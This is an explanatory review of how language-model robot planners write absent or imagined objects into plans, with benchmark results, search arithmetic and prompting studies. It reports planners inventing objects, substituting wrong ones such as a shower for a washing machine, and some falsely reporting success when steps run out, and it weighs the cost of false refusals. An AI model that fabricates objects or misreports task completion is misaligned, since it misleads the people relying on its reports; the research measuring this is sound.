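# Hallucinated objects and assumed room layouts in robot planning and navigation

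## How robots plan with language models, and where an imagined object enters

In robotics, a hallucinated object is one that a robot's plan or report treats as present although nothing the robot has observed supports it. The error can arise in a popular design for household robots, in which a large language model turns an everyday instruction into a sequence of actions. The model has learned, mostly from text, how kitchens and offices usually look. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of these errors in simulated homes, gives the example of an instruction to put the knives in the dishwasher in a kitchen that has no dishwasher. The model may include the dishwasher in its plan anyway. A model's prior is what it expects of a scene before observing it, and the prior here is reasonable because many kitchens have a dishwasher.

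### From camera image to arm movement

Most of these robots have a high-level planner and a low-level controller. In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025), the planner turns "make a salad" into sub-tasks, such as taking the lettuce out of the fridge, and the controller turns each sub-task into physical movement. The controller may be conventional motion-planning software, a library of fixed skills (go to, open, pick up, place) or a trained neural network.

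When someone asks a robot for a glass of water, its camera photographs the room and perception software converts the picture into a description. In the set-up that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, the description lists each object with its current state and the states it could take, so a tap might appear as closed, with open and closed as its options. Many robots also keep a map of where they saw things earlier. The planner receives the instruction and the description and writes out steps: go to the kitchen, open the cupboard, pick up the glass, fill it. A skill carries out each step, the camera photographs the scene again, and the planner's next prompt includes whether the step succeeded.

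Most of the systems that Wang and Karnik's team reviewed replan either after every action or only when an action fails. A robot that replans only on failure can keep a wrong assumption, such as an imagined object, for as long as every skill runs without an error.

Planners also differ in their input. Some receive only the text list, which makes hallucination easy to define. Chakraborty and colleagues count one whenever the output names an object missing from the scene or gives an object a state it cannot have. But the perception software behind the list can miss objects. If it overlooks a dishwasher, a plan that uses the dishwasher counts as a hallucination even though it works.

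A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, can plan directly from camera images. It can notice objects that no list contains, but there is then no inventory to check the plan against. The image also does not always influence the plan much. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM planner a written description of the scene along with the image. The robot succeeded notably more often when they built the description from boxes that the VLM had drawn around the objects, although the image already contained the same information. They suggest that VLMs tend to ignore images as tasks get harder. If so, a planner with a camera may still rely largely on words and the expectations that come with them.

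A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly, without a written plan. If the arm reaches for a mug that is not there, that movement is the first sign of the error. VLAs learn mostly from short recordings and perform poorly on long tasks, so developers now often add a VLM planner to give them instructions. In the control loop that Hu and colleagues describe, the planner looks at the scene and the history so far and issues a short command. The VLA acts on it until a success check or a timer returns control to the planner. They recommend setting the timer to roughly four to eight seconds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* is a planner of this kind. It leaves motor execution to a separate VLA and judges when a task is complete. The planner's command becomes the VLA's instruction, so if the planner imagines a mug, the instruction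 contains a false premise, which is an assumption that the scene contradicts.

### Absent objects, unseen objects and the need to guess

An absent object is not where the plan needs it, while an unseen object may be there but the robot has not yet observed it. The two can look the same from the kitchen doorway, but they call for different behaviour. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of seven simulated household tasks built around differences of this kind. Some versions hide the target in a closed container, and the robot should open things until it finds the target. Others remove the target and leave no substitute, and the robot should search the plausible places, report that the object is missing and finish the rest of the job.

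Older planning software avoided the question by making the closed-world assumption. Under this assumption, as *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022) defines it, a robot starts with complete knowledge and its records contain every true statement. The robot therefore treats anything missing from its records as nonexistent. If the records list no milk, a robot in front of a closed fridge would conclude that nobody can fetch any.

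Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based task planning for service robots*, point out that household objects are often moved and can hide one another, and that searching a whole home blindly takes too long to be practical. Since most of a home is out of view at any moment, the robot has to start from a guess about where things are.

Language models are good at supplying that guess. In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o multiple-choice questions, such as whether a toaster is in the kitchen, the bathroom, the living room or the garage. They used the probability the model gave each answer letter as the robot's starting belief. When the robot saw one object, it also raised its estimate of the odds of finding similar objects nearby. Planning and execution took 62.7%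 less time in simulation and 72.6% less on a real robot than with a baseline that used neither kind of common sense. The simulated homes came from a dataset that places objects where people would expect them, so a common-sense prior was bound to do well there, but Kim and colleagues report that the method also held up with misleading priors.

A planner that uses imagined objects needs to keep them marked as guesses until the robot has checked for them. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*. When a task needs a plate and the robot has not seen one, a language model proposes that there may be one in the kitchen fridge. The system stores this hypothesis as "unknown", along with the condition for testing it, which is that the robot is at the fridge and the fridge is open. The planner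 may include steps that use the imagined plate, but it must also include the step that checks for it. A vision-language model then sets the value to true or false, and if the plate is not there, the robot plans again. The team warns that without tracking hypotheses this way, wrong guesses cause silent failures, in which the robot carries on with a plan based on a false assumption. Their own system can still fail this way, because it treats a hypothesis as true if it comes without a test condition.

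Other developers put the caution into the prompt. One prompt in *CausGround* (2026) instructs the scene-describing model not to infer hidden contents and to mark objects that are out of view as "unknown".

### What a failed look is worth

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which a guess should give way when the robot looks and finds nothing. Suppose that a kitchen has a dishwasher with probability 0.8. The robot takes a full look, of a kind that would spot a dishwasher 90% of the time if there were one, and finds none. Assume also that the detector never reports a dishwasher where there is none. The blank result can then come about in two ways. Either the dishwasher is there and the robot missed it, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or there is no dishwasher, which has probability 0.2. The updated probability is the first as a share of both:

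P(dishwasher | none found) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29

A second, independent look that also finds no dishwasher lowers the probability from 0.29 to about 0.04. In odds, the robot starts at 4 to 1 in favour of a dishwasher, and each such look divides the odds by ten, to 0.4 to 1 and then 0.04 to 1.

At a probability of 0.29, the robot has good reason to look again for the dishwasher, but it should no longer plan as if one were there. At 0.04, even another look is hard to justify, and a planner that still writes "open the dishwasher" is giving its prior too much weight relative to the evidence.

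The calculation above assumes that each look is full and independent. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses an update rule that allows for partial looks. After a failed look, the rule multiplies the weight on a place by 1 − p·c, where p is the chance of detecting the object if it is visible and c is the share of the place the robot could see. A full look with p at 0.9 gives the factor of 0.1 used above. If the robot could see only half of the kitchen, the factor is 0.55, and the probability of a dishwasher drops only to about 0.69. If the camera faced the other way, c is zero and the probability doesn't change. Independence fails just as easily. When an open fridge door blocks the view, ten photographs from the same spot provide about as much evidence as one.

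Robots can also give up too early. The system in *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) has a "defer" action, which lets it end a task properly when the target is missing. In five trials on a real robot, the experimenters spoiled the camera's viewpoint, and the robot wrongly deferred every time. The sample is small, but it shows why failing to detect an object is, alone, poor evidence that the object is absent.

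The calculation above also depends on giving "no dishwasher" a probability of 0.2 from the start. Wang, Xue and colleagues spread their search weights only over surfaces in the home. If the robot doesn't find the object on the dining table, weight moves to other surfaces, such as the kitchen island, and never to the possibility that the object isn't in the home. The object was missing from the home in 22 of their 150 search trials, and all 22 counted as failures. Kim and colleagues likewise divide belief among known rooms and surfaces. An earlier paper, *Combining Answer Set Programming and POMDPs for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2013), keeps a separate probability that the target exists at all and updates it with each observation.

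A language model that writes a plan in one go does not do this arithmetic explicitly. The list of visible objects and the learned expectation both influence each word it predicts. A bare list also doesn't show whether the robot inspected the whole kitchen or only one corner.

### Four ways in

An imagined object can enter through the instruction, when the user names something that is not there and the planner plans as if it were. Chakraborty and colleagues produced a mild version of this by taking a task about putting books on a shelf and adding a stray warning not to bump into the printer. The scene had no printer. One model wrote a goal that the robot must not touch the printer, and gave the printer an identification number in the same format as the real objects.

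The planner itself can also add the object. People leave most of a task unsaid, so the planner often has to add things that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a computer and keyboard when it is told to write an email. This becomes a problem when the room doesn't contain them. Chakraborty and colleagues deleted both the soap and the washing machine from the scene of a laundry task and found that models tended to add back the washing machine but not the soap, which they attribute to a strong bias towards things that usually occur together.

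Perception is a third source. A detector may report a dishwasher where there is a cupboard door, or a map may hold an outdated record. In one task that Muriki and colleagues built, the robot's memory places a jug on the dining table when the jug is in the fridge. They do not count relying on this stale record as a hallucination, which seems right, since the record came from an observation, though an old one.

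Finally, the policy that moves the arm may reach for the place where an object usually stands. If a VLA's training scenes always had a mug beside the sink, it may reach there even when the mug is missing, regardless of the planner's instructions.

Which remedies can work depends on where the imagined object enters. Comparing the plan with the list of observed objects can catch an imagined dishwasher that came from the instruction or the planner, but not one that is on the list by mistake. The comparison also does not check a VLA's movements.

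### What the robot does next

The mildest outcome is a failed action. The robot tries to open an object that is not there, and the skill returns an error that the planner can use to revise its plan.

A search without an end wastes more of the robot's effort. In the benchmark that Muriki and colleagues ran in October 2026, the strongest planner was an adaptation of ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning, picks one action, reads the result and repeats. All the planners ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they tried to use non-existent objects in at most 0.2% of episodes, but they still handled missing objects badly. When the target was missing, some of the failed ReAct runs kept exploring and returned to places the robot had already searched. ReAct's efficiency-weighted score for task completion was 14 percentage points lower than on the ordinary version of the tasks, even though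 the scoring left out every requirement that depended on the missing object.

Sometimes the robot chooses the wrong substitute for a missing object. Substitution is often appropriate, and Muriki and colleagues give credit for replacements they approved beforehand. But Chakraborty and colleagues found that one model, when told to turn on a missing washing machine, turned on the shower instead. Counting hallucinated objects would not catch this error, because the shower was in the room.

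Physical harm is the outcome people worry about most, and it has the least evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues warn of a robot that leaves sharp knives in an empty cabinet or tries to press buttons on a bare wall, but their experiments stopped at written goals, and no robot arm moved.

The last outcome is a false report of success. Some planners stop when they run out of steps, whether or not the task is done. Muriki and colleagues saw this in some runs of their version of VLM-TAMP, a system in which a VLM sets subgoals and conventional planning software works out the actions. A separate success check would help, but the checker is often a VLM too, and it can make the same assumptions as the planner. To make their checker as accurate as possible, Hu and colleagues gave it information from the simulator that a robot in a real kitchen would not have. They found that the robot tolerated moderate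 errors in the check but did much worse when the errors were large.

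## Planners that write absent objects into their plans

A planner writes text, so researchers can count the absent objects in a plan by comparing the names it uses with the names of the things in the scene. A name that matches nothing may come from the user's instruction, from the way the task is usually done, or from the model's learned associations between objects that go together.

### Where the extra objects come from

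A planner that turns a request into a goal tends to reuse the words of the request. In one prompt by Chakraborty and colleagues, the task was to place a book on the shelf, but the scene contained only a scanner, a table and a floor. A model still wrote the goal that the book should be on top of the shelf. In another prompt, they removed the books from the scene but kept the instruction to pack "the books" into a carton. The model wrote goals for two books and gave each an identification number. The instruction didn't say how many books there were, so the model apparently added a second one because the word was plural.

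Plans written by language models can include objects that nobody mentioned. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), an early study of such plans, gave GPT-3 the name of a household task and one example plan for a different task. Human judges thought the plans from the largest version would complete the task about 78% of the time, against 70% for plans that people had written. Yet only 8% of the GPT-3 plans would run in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. Some plans could fail because the simulator didn't recognise their format or a word in them, so the other 92% is not a hallucination rate. But assumptions about the scene were also part of the problem. Asked to order a pizza, for example, a model may assume that the robot is already at a computer and tell it to find a pizza shop online and check out, which the simulated robot can't do.

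Knowledge of which objects tend to appear together can be useful when a system treats it as a guess. *HOLM* ("Hallucinating Objects with Language Models", 2022) prompts a language model for such pairs of objects and uses the answers to guess what lies in the part of a scene that the camera has not shown. It did better than earlier methods on two datasets that test whether a system can find the thing a phrase refers to. A planner draws on the same knowledge when it adds a washing machine to a laundry task, but the plan does not mark the machine as a guess.

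Planners may write an absent object into a plan even when they have read the object list correctly. Chakraborty's team looked at the reasoning that two small models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), wrote out before answering. For a laundry task in a scene with only a table, a cupboard and a plate, one model wrote that the list had no washing machine. It included one anyway, writing that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". Written reasoning is not always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer.

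### Early planners and their object lists

The obvious remedy is to give the planner a list of the objects present. *Socratic Models* (2022) did this for a simulated robot arm with blocks and bowls on a table. A detector listed the objects, a language model used the list to write pick-and-place steps, and a trained policy carried them out. Errors in the list could therefore carry over into the plan. To make detection reliable, the team placed the camera overhead, used only four colours, and referred to the blocks as "boxes" and the bowls as "circles".

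In the same work, a false detection also entered a language model's text, though in a system for describing video and not in the robot. The system kept a written log of a day filmed from a person's point of view. The image model wrongly detected a hamster on a staircase, and the language model wrote it into the log. When someone later asked whom the person had interacted with, the system named a woman and a hamster.

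The language model could also drop unlikely detections. When the image model proposed a nursing home, a landfill and a living room as possible locations, along with wine and a woman, the language model settled on a glass of wine with a friend. The team found this useful for removing bad detections, but warned that it could also discard a rare event that had really happened.

*ProgPrompt* (2022) noted that free-form plans may contain actions that a given robot cannot perform in its current surroundings. To address this, it structured the prompt like a computer program that specifies the available actions and objects.

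A stricter approach is to allow only steps that the environment accepts. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, a second language model replaced each step GPT-3 wrote with the most similar of 47,522 permitted steps. The share of plans that would run rose from 8% to 73%, while the share that judges accepted fell from 78% to 66%. This kind of method can replace an absent object with a wrong one, because it can always find a most similar step, even when nothing in the scene is suitable. To limit poor matches, the study's method ended the plan early if the best candidate scored too low.

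### When the scene does not fit the task

The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues are the most detailed measurement of these errors. They started from prompts in an existing benchmark, each with an instruction and a text list of objects and their states. The model had to write the goal in a formal notation, such as "soap inside washing machine" or "washing machine on". The team then created mismatches between the instruction and the list in four ways:

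- They added up to three irrelevant household objects to the instruction, like the printer in the example in Section 1.
- They removed objects that the task needed from the list.
- They renamed the objects in the list, so that the instruction mentioned a bucket and the list had a pail.
- They replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene.

This gave 2,574 prompts, 1,596 in VirtualHome and 978 in BEHAVIOR, another simulator of household tasks. The team tested 12 models on them, from small ones that could run on a robot to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are now old, so the patterns in the results matter more than the exact scores.

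They used two measures from research on image captions. The first is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance):

CHAIR = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

The second is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which works from a list of objects known to be missing and asks of each one whether the output mentions it:

POPE = missing objects that the output mentions / missing objects asked about

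Suppose a laundry scene has no washing machine, but a model writes a goal with soap, clothes and a washing machine. One of the three objects is hallucinated, so CHAIR is 33%. If the goal also mentions a basket, a shirt and a shelf that are all present, CHAIR falls to 17%, although the robot faces the same problem. POPE, with one question about the washing machine, is 100% in both cases.

The table gives CHAIR for objects in VirtualHome, in per cent, for eight of the configurations.

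| Model | Original prompts | Irrelevant objects added | Needed objects removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
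| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |

GPT-4o's hallucination rate was only 1.0% on ordinary prompts but rose to 36.8% when every object it needed was missing. In that setting, it mentioned 61% of the missing objects, as measured by POPE.

Stray objects in the instruction were mostly a problem for small models. Gemma 2 9B mentioned 81% of them, GPT-4o about 3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash none. The stronger models had much more trouble leaving out objects that the task needed but the scene lacked. When the team removed needed objects from the scene, GPT-4o still named 31% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46%.

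The column for renamed objects deserves less weight. A model that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" counts as hallucinating, but the pail is there, and a robot would not search for a second container. Software that looks up objects by exact name would fail, which is a real but different defect. The team reports that renaming caused the least hallucination overall, but it was the worst setting for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

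Rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, where instructions spell out each object and where it should go, than in VirtualHome, where tasks leave more for the model to fill in. The two measures also diverged in VirtualHome. With unrelated scenes, Gemma 2 9B had a CHAIR of 73% but a POPE of only 20%. The model may have usually left the goal empty and, when it did write one, filled it with objects missing from the scene. An empty answer lowers POPE but adds nothing to either count in CHAIR.

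One could reasonably object to calling all of this hallucination, because the models were translating a request into a goal, and "washing machine on" accurately states what the user wanted. On that reading, the fault would lie with whatever software accepts the goal without checking that the machine exists. Chakraborty's team counts it as the model's error because later stages plan from the goal and inherit the mistake. The reasoning traces partly support them, since the small models did discuss whether the object was in the scene. But the study scored only written goals, so it doesn't show how many would have led to a wrong movement and how many to a harmless "object not found".

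### Using the wrong object instead

A planner can also avoid every missing object and still get the task wrong. In the example from Section 1, the scene listed only a bathroom and a shower, and the model turned on the shower when there was no washing machine. In another example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the instruction was to pick up a cat and stroke it. The model wrote that there was no cat and the goal couldn't be met, then set a goal to pick up some clothes and hold them. Asked to wax the dust off a vehicle, a model planned to remove dust from a bed and a door.

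These plans get perfect scores on both CHAIR and POPE because everything in them exists. The team therefore counted how often, among outputs without hallucinations, the model refused or returned an empty goal, which they considered the right response when needed objects were missing. With unrelated scenes, Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 74% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43%, and Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large less than 20%. When the team removed only some of the objects, the highest rate was 20% and the others were below 10%.

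The second set of figures probably understates how well the models did. If the soap is missing but the washing machine is there, a robot can still load the clothes and report that it found no soap. The benchmark by Muriki and colleagues gives credit for this, so an empty goal would be the wrong answer there. The first set is the fairer test because a completely unrelated scene leaves no part of the task to do.

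Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model in the study whose refusals sometimes included an explanation, for example that there was no information about a light. The other models refused by returning empty goals. This is a problem for the next program in the chain, because an empty goal could mean either that the task is impossible or that nothing needs doing.

### Pictures and second attempts

A camera image might be expected to help, since it shows the planner the scene. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three small vision-language models, adding irrelevant objects to the instruction and giving each model the scene as an image, a text list, or both. The figures are POPE, in per cent.

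| Model | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 31.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7 | 33.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Vision 11B | 46.9 | 41.5 | 36.4 |

The image alone was the worst input for all three, which fits the finding by Hu and colleagues in Section 1 that a written scene description improved on the image. The gap between image and text is small, though, and combining them still left a quarter to a third of the stray objects in the output. The test covers only mismatches created by removing an object, such as a washing machine, from the text list. Removing it from the image would require changing the simulated room, which the team left for later work.

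They also asked three small text models for a second attempt, using two kinds of feedback. General feedback told the model only that its answer was inconsistent with the scene, while specific feedback named the missing objects and asked it to revise. With unrelated scenes, the models first mentioned between 66% and 71% of the missing objects. General feedback reduced this to between 55% and 61%, and specific feedback to between 25% and 42%. Specific feedback worked far better on stray objects in the instruction, where it nearly eliminated the error in two models and cut it from 81% to 5% in the third.

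Even when told that the scene had no washing machine, a small model still often included one in its goal if the task required it. The specific version also assumes that something has already identified the missing objects, and a robot would need a separate module to do this by comparing the plan with perception. Chakraborty's team didn't try second attempts with the larger models, which might have made better use of the feedback.

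### Instructions that a robot should decline

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested more recent models on photographs from five real robot datasets. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, has 1,250 images, 250 from each dataset, and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Abstention covers refusing, reporting a problem or asking a question.

The team generated the instructions automatically. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each image in a fixed format, listing the objects, their states and positions, plus some objects that were not there. Fixed rules then picked out candidates, such as two similar bowls or a monitor that was already off, and templates turned them into instructions.

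The largest of the eight categories covers missing objects and has one instruction per image, such as a request for a rubber duck when there is none. Others include requests that could refer to several objects, requests such as "move that over there", requests that need a sense the robot lacks, and contradictory requests. The "false premise" category is narrower than the usual meaning of the term. It covers requests for something already done, such as turning off a monitor that is off, but not requests for missing objects, which have their own category.

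Each model received the image, the instruction and a prompt that described the model as a robot with a camera and a gripper. GPT-5.4 Mini then classified each response as acting or abstaining. Its labels matched the final human labels on 97.5% of the 200 responses that four people had also labelled. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which each model abstained.

| Model | All instructions | Missing object | Several possible objects |
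|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0 | 75.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 59.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8 | 47.7 | 3.8 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5 | 31.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2 | 23.2 | 1.4 |

The average for missing objects was 41.3%, the highest of any category, but individual results ranged from 10% to 75%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind built specifically to plan for robots, came only fourth of the six. Size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family, where the full model, Mini and Nano all abstained on between 12% and 15% of the instructions.

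Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted for absent objects that would be surprising in the scene, so that nobody could argue that they might be just out of view. This makes the labels safer, but it should also make the task easier for the planner, because its prior for a typical workshop gives it no reason to include a rubber duck. When a model plans to fetch one anyway, the cause is probably the instruction. An ordinary kitchen without a dishwasher is a harder case, because both the instruction and the prior suggest that the dishwasher is there. These models may therefore decline less often in such a kitchen than the 41.3% measured on this benchmark.

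Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have had a small advantage, because the labels came from its own descriptions. If it misread an image the same way twice, its wrong answer would count as correct. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the descriptions can carry through to the labels.

To learn what the models did instead of abstaining, the team had GPT-5.4 Mini describe each of GPT-5.4's failures and group the descriptions. In the largest group, with 964 cases, the model picked one plausible target when the instruction was ambiguous. In 702 cases it treated an uncertain object as visually confirmed. In another 430 it invented an object, such as a red card beside a box, and described picking it up. In a further 287 it proposed searching for the missing object and then continuing the task. Smaller groups included 90 cases in which the model chose a lookalike, such as a toy apple instead of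 a real one.

These counts are rough because a language model made up the groups as it went along, and several overlap. For example, "overconfident grounding" and "overconfident targeting" are separate groups with nearly the same description. But a 2026 model working from real photographs both invented and substituted objects, so such errors don't arise only from artificial text lists.

### More reasoning, fewer refusals

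Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini generally caught fewer impossible requests when it reasoned more. It abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning turned off, 14.8% at the low setting, 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. For missing objects, abstention fell at every step, from 12.7% with reasoning off to 9.4%, 7.0% and 4.6%. For requests that needed a missing sense, such as smell, it rose from 26% to 41% at the low setting, then fell at the higher settings.

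The older results from Chakraborty and colleagues are similar. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's CHAIR on unrelated scenes rose from 18.4% to 36.0%, and the model also did worse when needed objects were missing. But it made less than half as many errors with renamed objects and mentioned fewer stray objects. Thinking seems to have made the model match names to the list more carefully and also try harder to complete the task.

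Yeke's team suggests that models use the extra deliberation to build a workaround. In the DeepSeek traces, for example, the model moves from "not listed" to "implied" in a few sentences. The pattern appears in two studies with different models and inputs, which makes it credible for this kind of test, but RoboAbstention's evidence on reasoning levels comes from one model family. Some of the additional plans may also have been sensible, such as a plan to look around first, which the judge could count as acting.

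### What a prompt can change

The standard prompt in RoboAbstention told the model to respond with what it would do to complete the task, and to be concise and action-oriented. It didn't mention refusing or asking. The team then tried three other prompts on a subset of 1,000 instructions. One included a policy listing the situations in which to abstain. Another gave nine worked examples, eight of abstaining and one of acting. The third combined the policy and the examples.

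| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Abstention policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The jump from 18% to 94% without retraining means that the model could already detect most of these problems, but the standard prompt apparently led it to produce a plan anyway. This is more hopeful than the finding from the 2025 experiments, where small models kept naming a missing object even after a correction. It also makes the wording of a planner's prompt a safety issue.

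The size of the jump should be treated with some caution, because the new prompts closely match the test. The policy covers the benchmark's categories almost one by one, with a worked example for each. A robot in a home will meet problems its prompt doesn't list.

A bigger gap is that all 6,069 instructions call for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. Neither the benchmark nor the paper's appendix includes feasible instructions as a control, and the results therefore don't show how often the prompted models would refuse a request they should carry out.

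The missing figure, the false refusal rate, could easily decide whether the prompt is usable. Suppose that 5 in 100 household instructions name something that isn't there, and that a planner declines 93.6% of those. Suppose also that the prompt makes it decline 10% of the ordinary ones, an illustrative figure. Out of 100 instructions, it would decline about 4.7 bad ones and 9.5 good ones, so about two in three refusals would be mistakes. At a false refusal rate of 1%, it would wrongly decline about one instruction in 100, which most people would probably accept. A test of abstention needs to measure both correct and false refusals. It should also count questions separately from refusals, since a question takes the user a few seconds and a refusal leaves the task undone. Some planners use a statistical rule to decide when to ask.

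### When searching is the right answer

A single photograph can't show whether an object is absent or just out of view. If a user asks for a coffee mug and the camera shows a bare desk, the most useful response is to go and look for one. The RoboAbstention prompt tells the model that it can move around locally.

The scoring by Yeke and colleagues treats plans to search for a missing object inconsistently. The judge's instructions count "I would first scan the area to locate it" as abstaining, but 287 of GPT-5.4's responses were counted as failures for searching and then acting, including a plan to scan a desk for a missing note and pick it up once found. The difference seems to be whether the model also says what it will do after finding the object. That hardly matters to the user, because a plan to look for the note and pick it up if it is there is a good one, provided that the robot actually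 stops if it finds nothing.

Counting search responses as correct would have a limited effect on the headline result. GPT-5.4 abstained on 780 instructions. Adding all 287 search responses to its correct answers would raise its score from 12.9% to 17.6%, which is still very low. The effect could be larger for missing objects alone. If all 287 responses concerned a missing object, GPT-5.4's rate on those instructions would rise from 10% to 33%, though this is an upper limit. Most of its failures were confident plans built on a target it had picked or made up, and these would still count as failures.

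Newer planners may include absent objects less often. The 16.5% figure is for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind has since followed with ER 2. The planners that Muriki and colleagues ran on GPT-5.6 Luna almost never tried to use non-existent objects. But the strongest of them got feedback after every action, while the models in the two studies above answered once, from a single list or photograph. The low rate may be due as much to that feedback as to the newer model.

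## Guessing what is in closed containers and unseen rooms

From the kitchen doorway, a robot's camera can see the fridge but not what is inside it. When someone asks for milk, a planner can produce the plan "open the fridge, take the milk", which assumes the milk is there, and the last step fails if there is none. Alternatively, it can assign a probability to each place the milk might be, choose where to look first, and add the step of taking the milk once the camera has shown it. This set of probabilities is called a belief. Roboticists call a problem in which the robot has to act on a belief, because it cannot see the whole situation, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

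The first kind of plan depends on correct guesses about storage, and even people often guess wrong. For *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) collected 100 cases from real kitchens, each with a photograph and an item whose true storage place a participant had marked. Most of the items were bottle openers, Tupperware, painkillers and screwdrivers. People who saw only the photograph picked the right drawer or cupboard about 30% of the time. Random guessing would score roughly 5%, since each picture has about 19 containers, so common sense helps a great deal. But at that accuracy, a plan that names one drawer would fail more than two times in three.

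### Choosing what to open first

Suppose a robot needs scissors and always finds them if it checks the right place. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the scissors being in a drawer, 0.25 to a cupboard, 0.1 to the counter and 0.05 to their not being in the kitchen. Checking the drawer takes 30 seconds, the cupboard 10 and the counter 2.

If the robot starts with the likeliest place, it always spends 30 seconds on the drawer. It goes on to the cupboard in the 40% of cases where the drawer has no scissors, and to the counter in the remaining 15%:

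30 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 = 34.3 seconds

Alternatively, it can divide each probability by the time the check takes. This gives 0.05 per second for the counter, 0.025 for the cupboard and 0.02 for the drawer. Checking in that order takes:

2 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.65 × 30 = 30.5 seconds

Checking places in descending order of probability divided by checking time gives the shortest average search when the checking times are fixed. Suppose two places checked one after the other have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of holding the object and take times t₁ and t₂ to check. Checking the first place first saves t₂ whenever the object is there, or p₁t₂ on average. The opposite order saves p₂t₁ on average. The first place should therefore go first if p₁t₂ is larger than p₂t₁, that is, if p₁/t₁ is larger than p₂/t₂. Any order that breaks this rule has two neighbouring places the wrong way round, and swapping them shortens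 the average search.

| Where the scissors are | Probability | Counter, cupboard, drawer | Drawer, cupboard, counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 0.60 | 42 s | 30 s |
| Cupboard | 0.25 | 12 s | 40 s |
| Counter | 0.10 | 2 s | 42 s |
| Not in the kitchen | 0.05 | 42 s | 42 s |

The better search order is slower in the most common case but faster on average. The table also shows how much a wrong prior slows the search. In a household that always leaves its scissors on the counter, a robot that starts with the drawer needs 42 seconds to find them instead of 2. As long as the robot gives every place some probability, a bad guess only makes the search longer.

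As with the dishwasher in Section 1, each failed check changes the robot's belief. If the scissors are not on the counter or in the cupboard, the probability that they are in the drawer rises to 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92, and the probability that they are not in the kitchen rises from 0.05 to about 0.08. If they are not in the drawer either, the robot should report that they are missing.

In a real home, the time needed to reach a cupboard depends on where the robot is standing, so the planner has to compare whole routes. Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments*, ask a language model only for the probability P that a container holds the object. A conventional planner then works out the expected cost Q of searching container a:

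Q(a) = D(a) + R(a) + (1 − P(a)) × Q(best next container)

D is the distance to the container and R is the time needed to search it. If the planner updates P after each failed check, the formula gives the same 30.5 seconds for the scissors. The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of containers, so the planner considers at most eight at a time.

The team compared this with two simpler methods in 150 simulated homes. The robot knew the rooms and the furniture but not what was in or on it. The table shows the average travel cost (lower is better).

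| Method | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the model's probabilities, best prompt | 242 | 216 |
| The same planner, with a prompt that leaves out the house | 264 | 266 |
| Model picks the next container itself | 275 | 233 |
| Nearest container first, no model | 354 | 354 |

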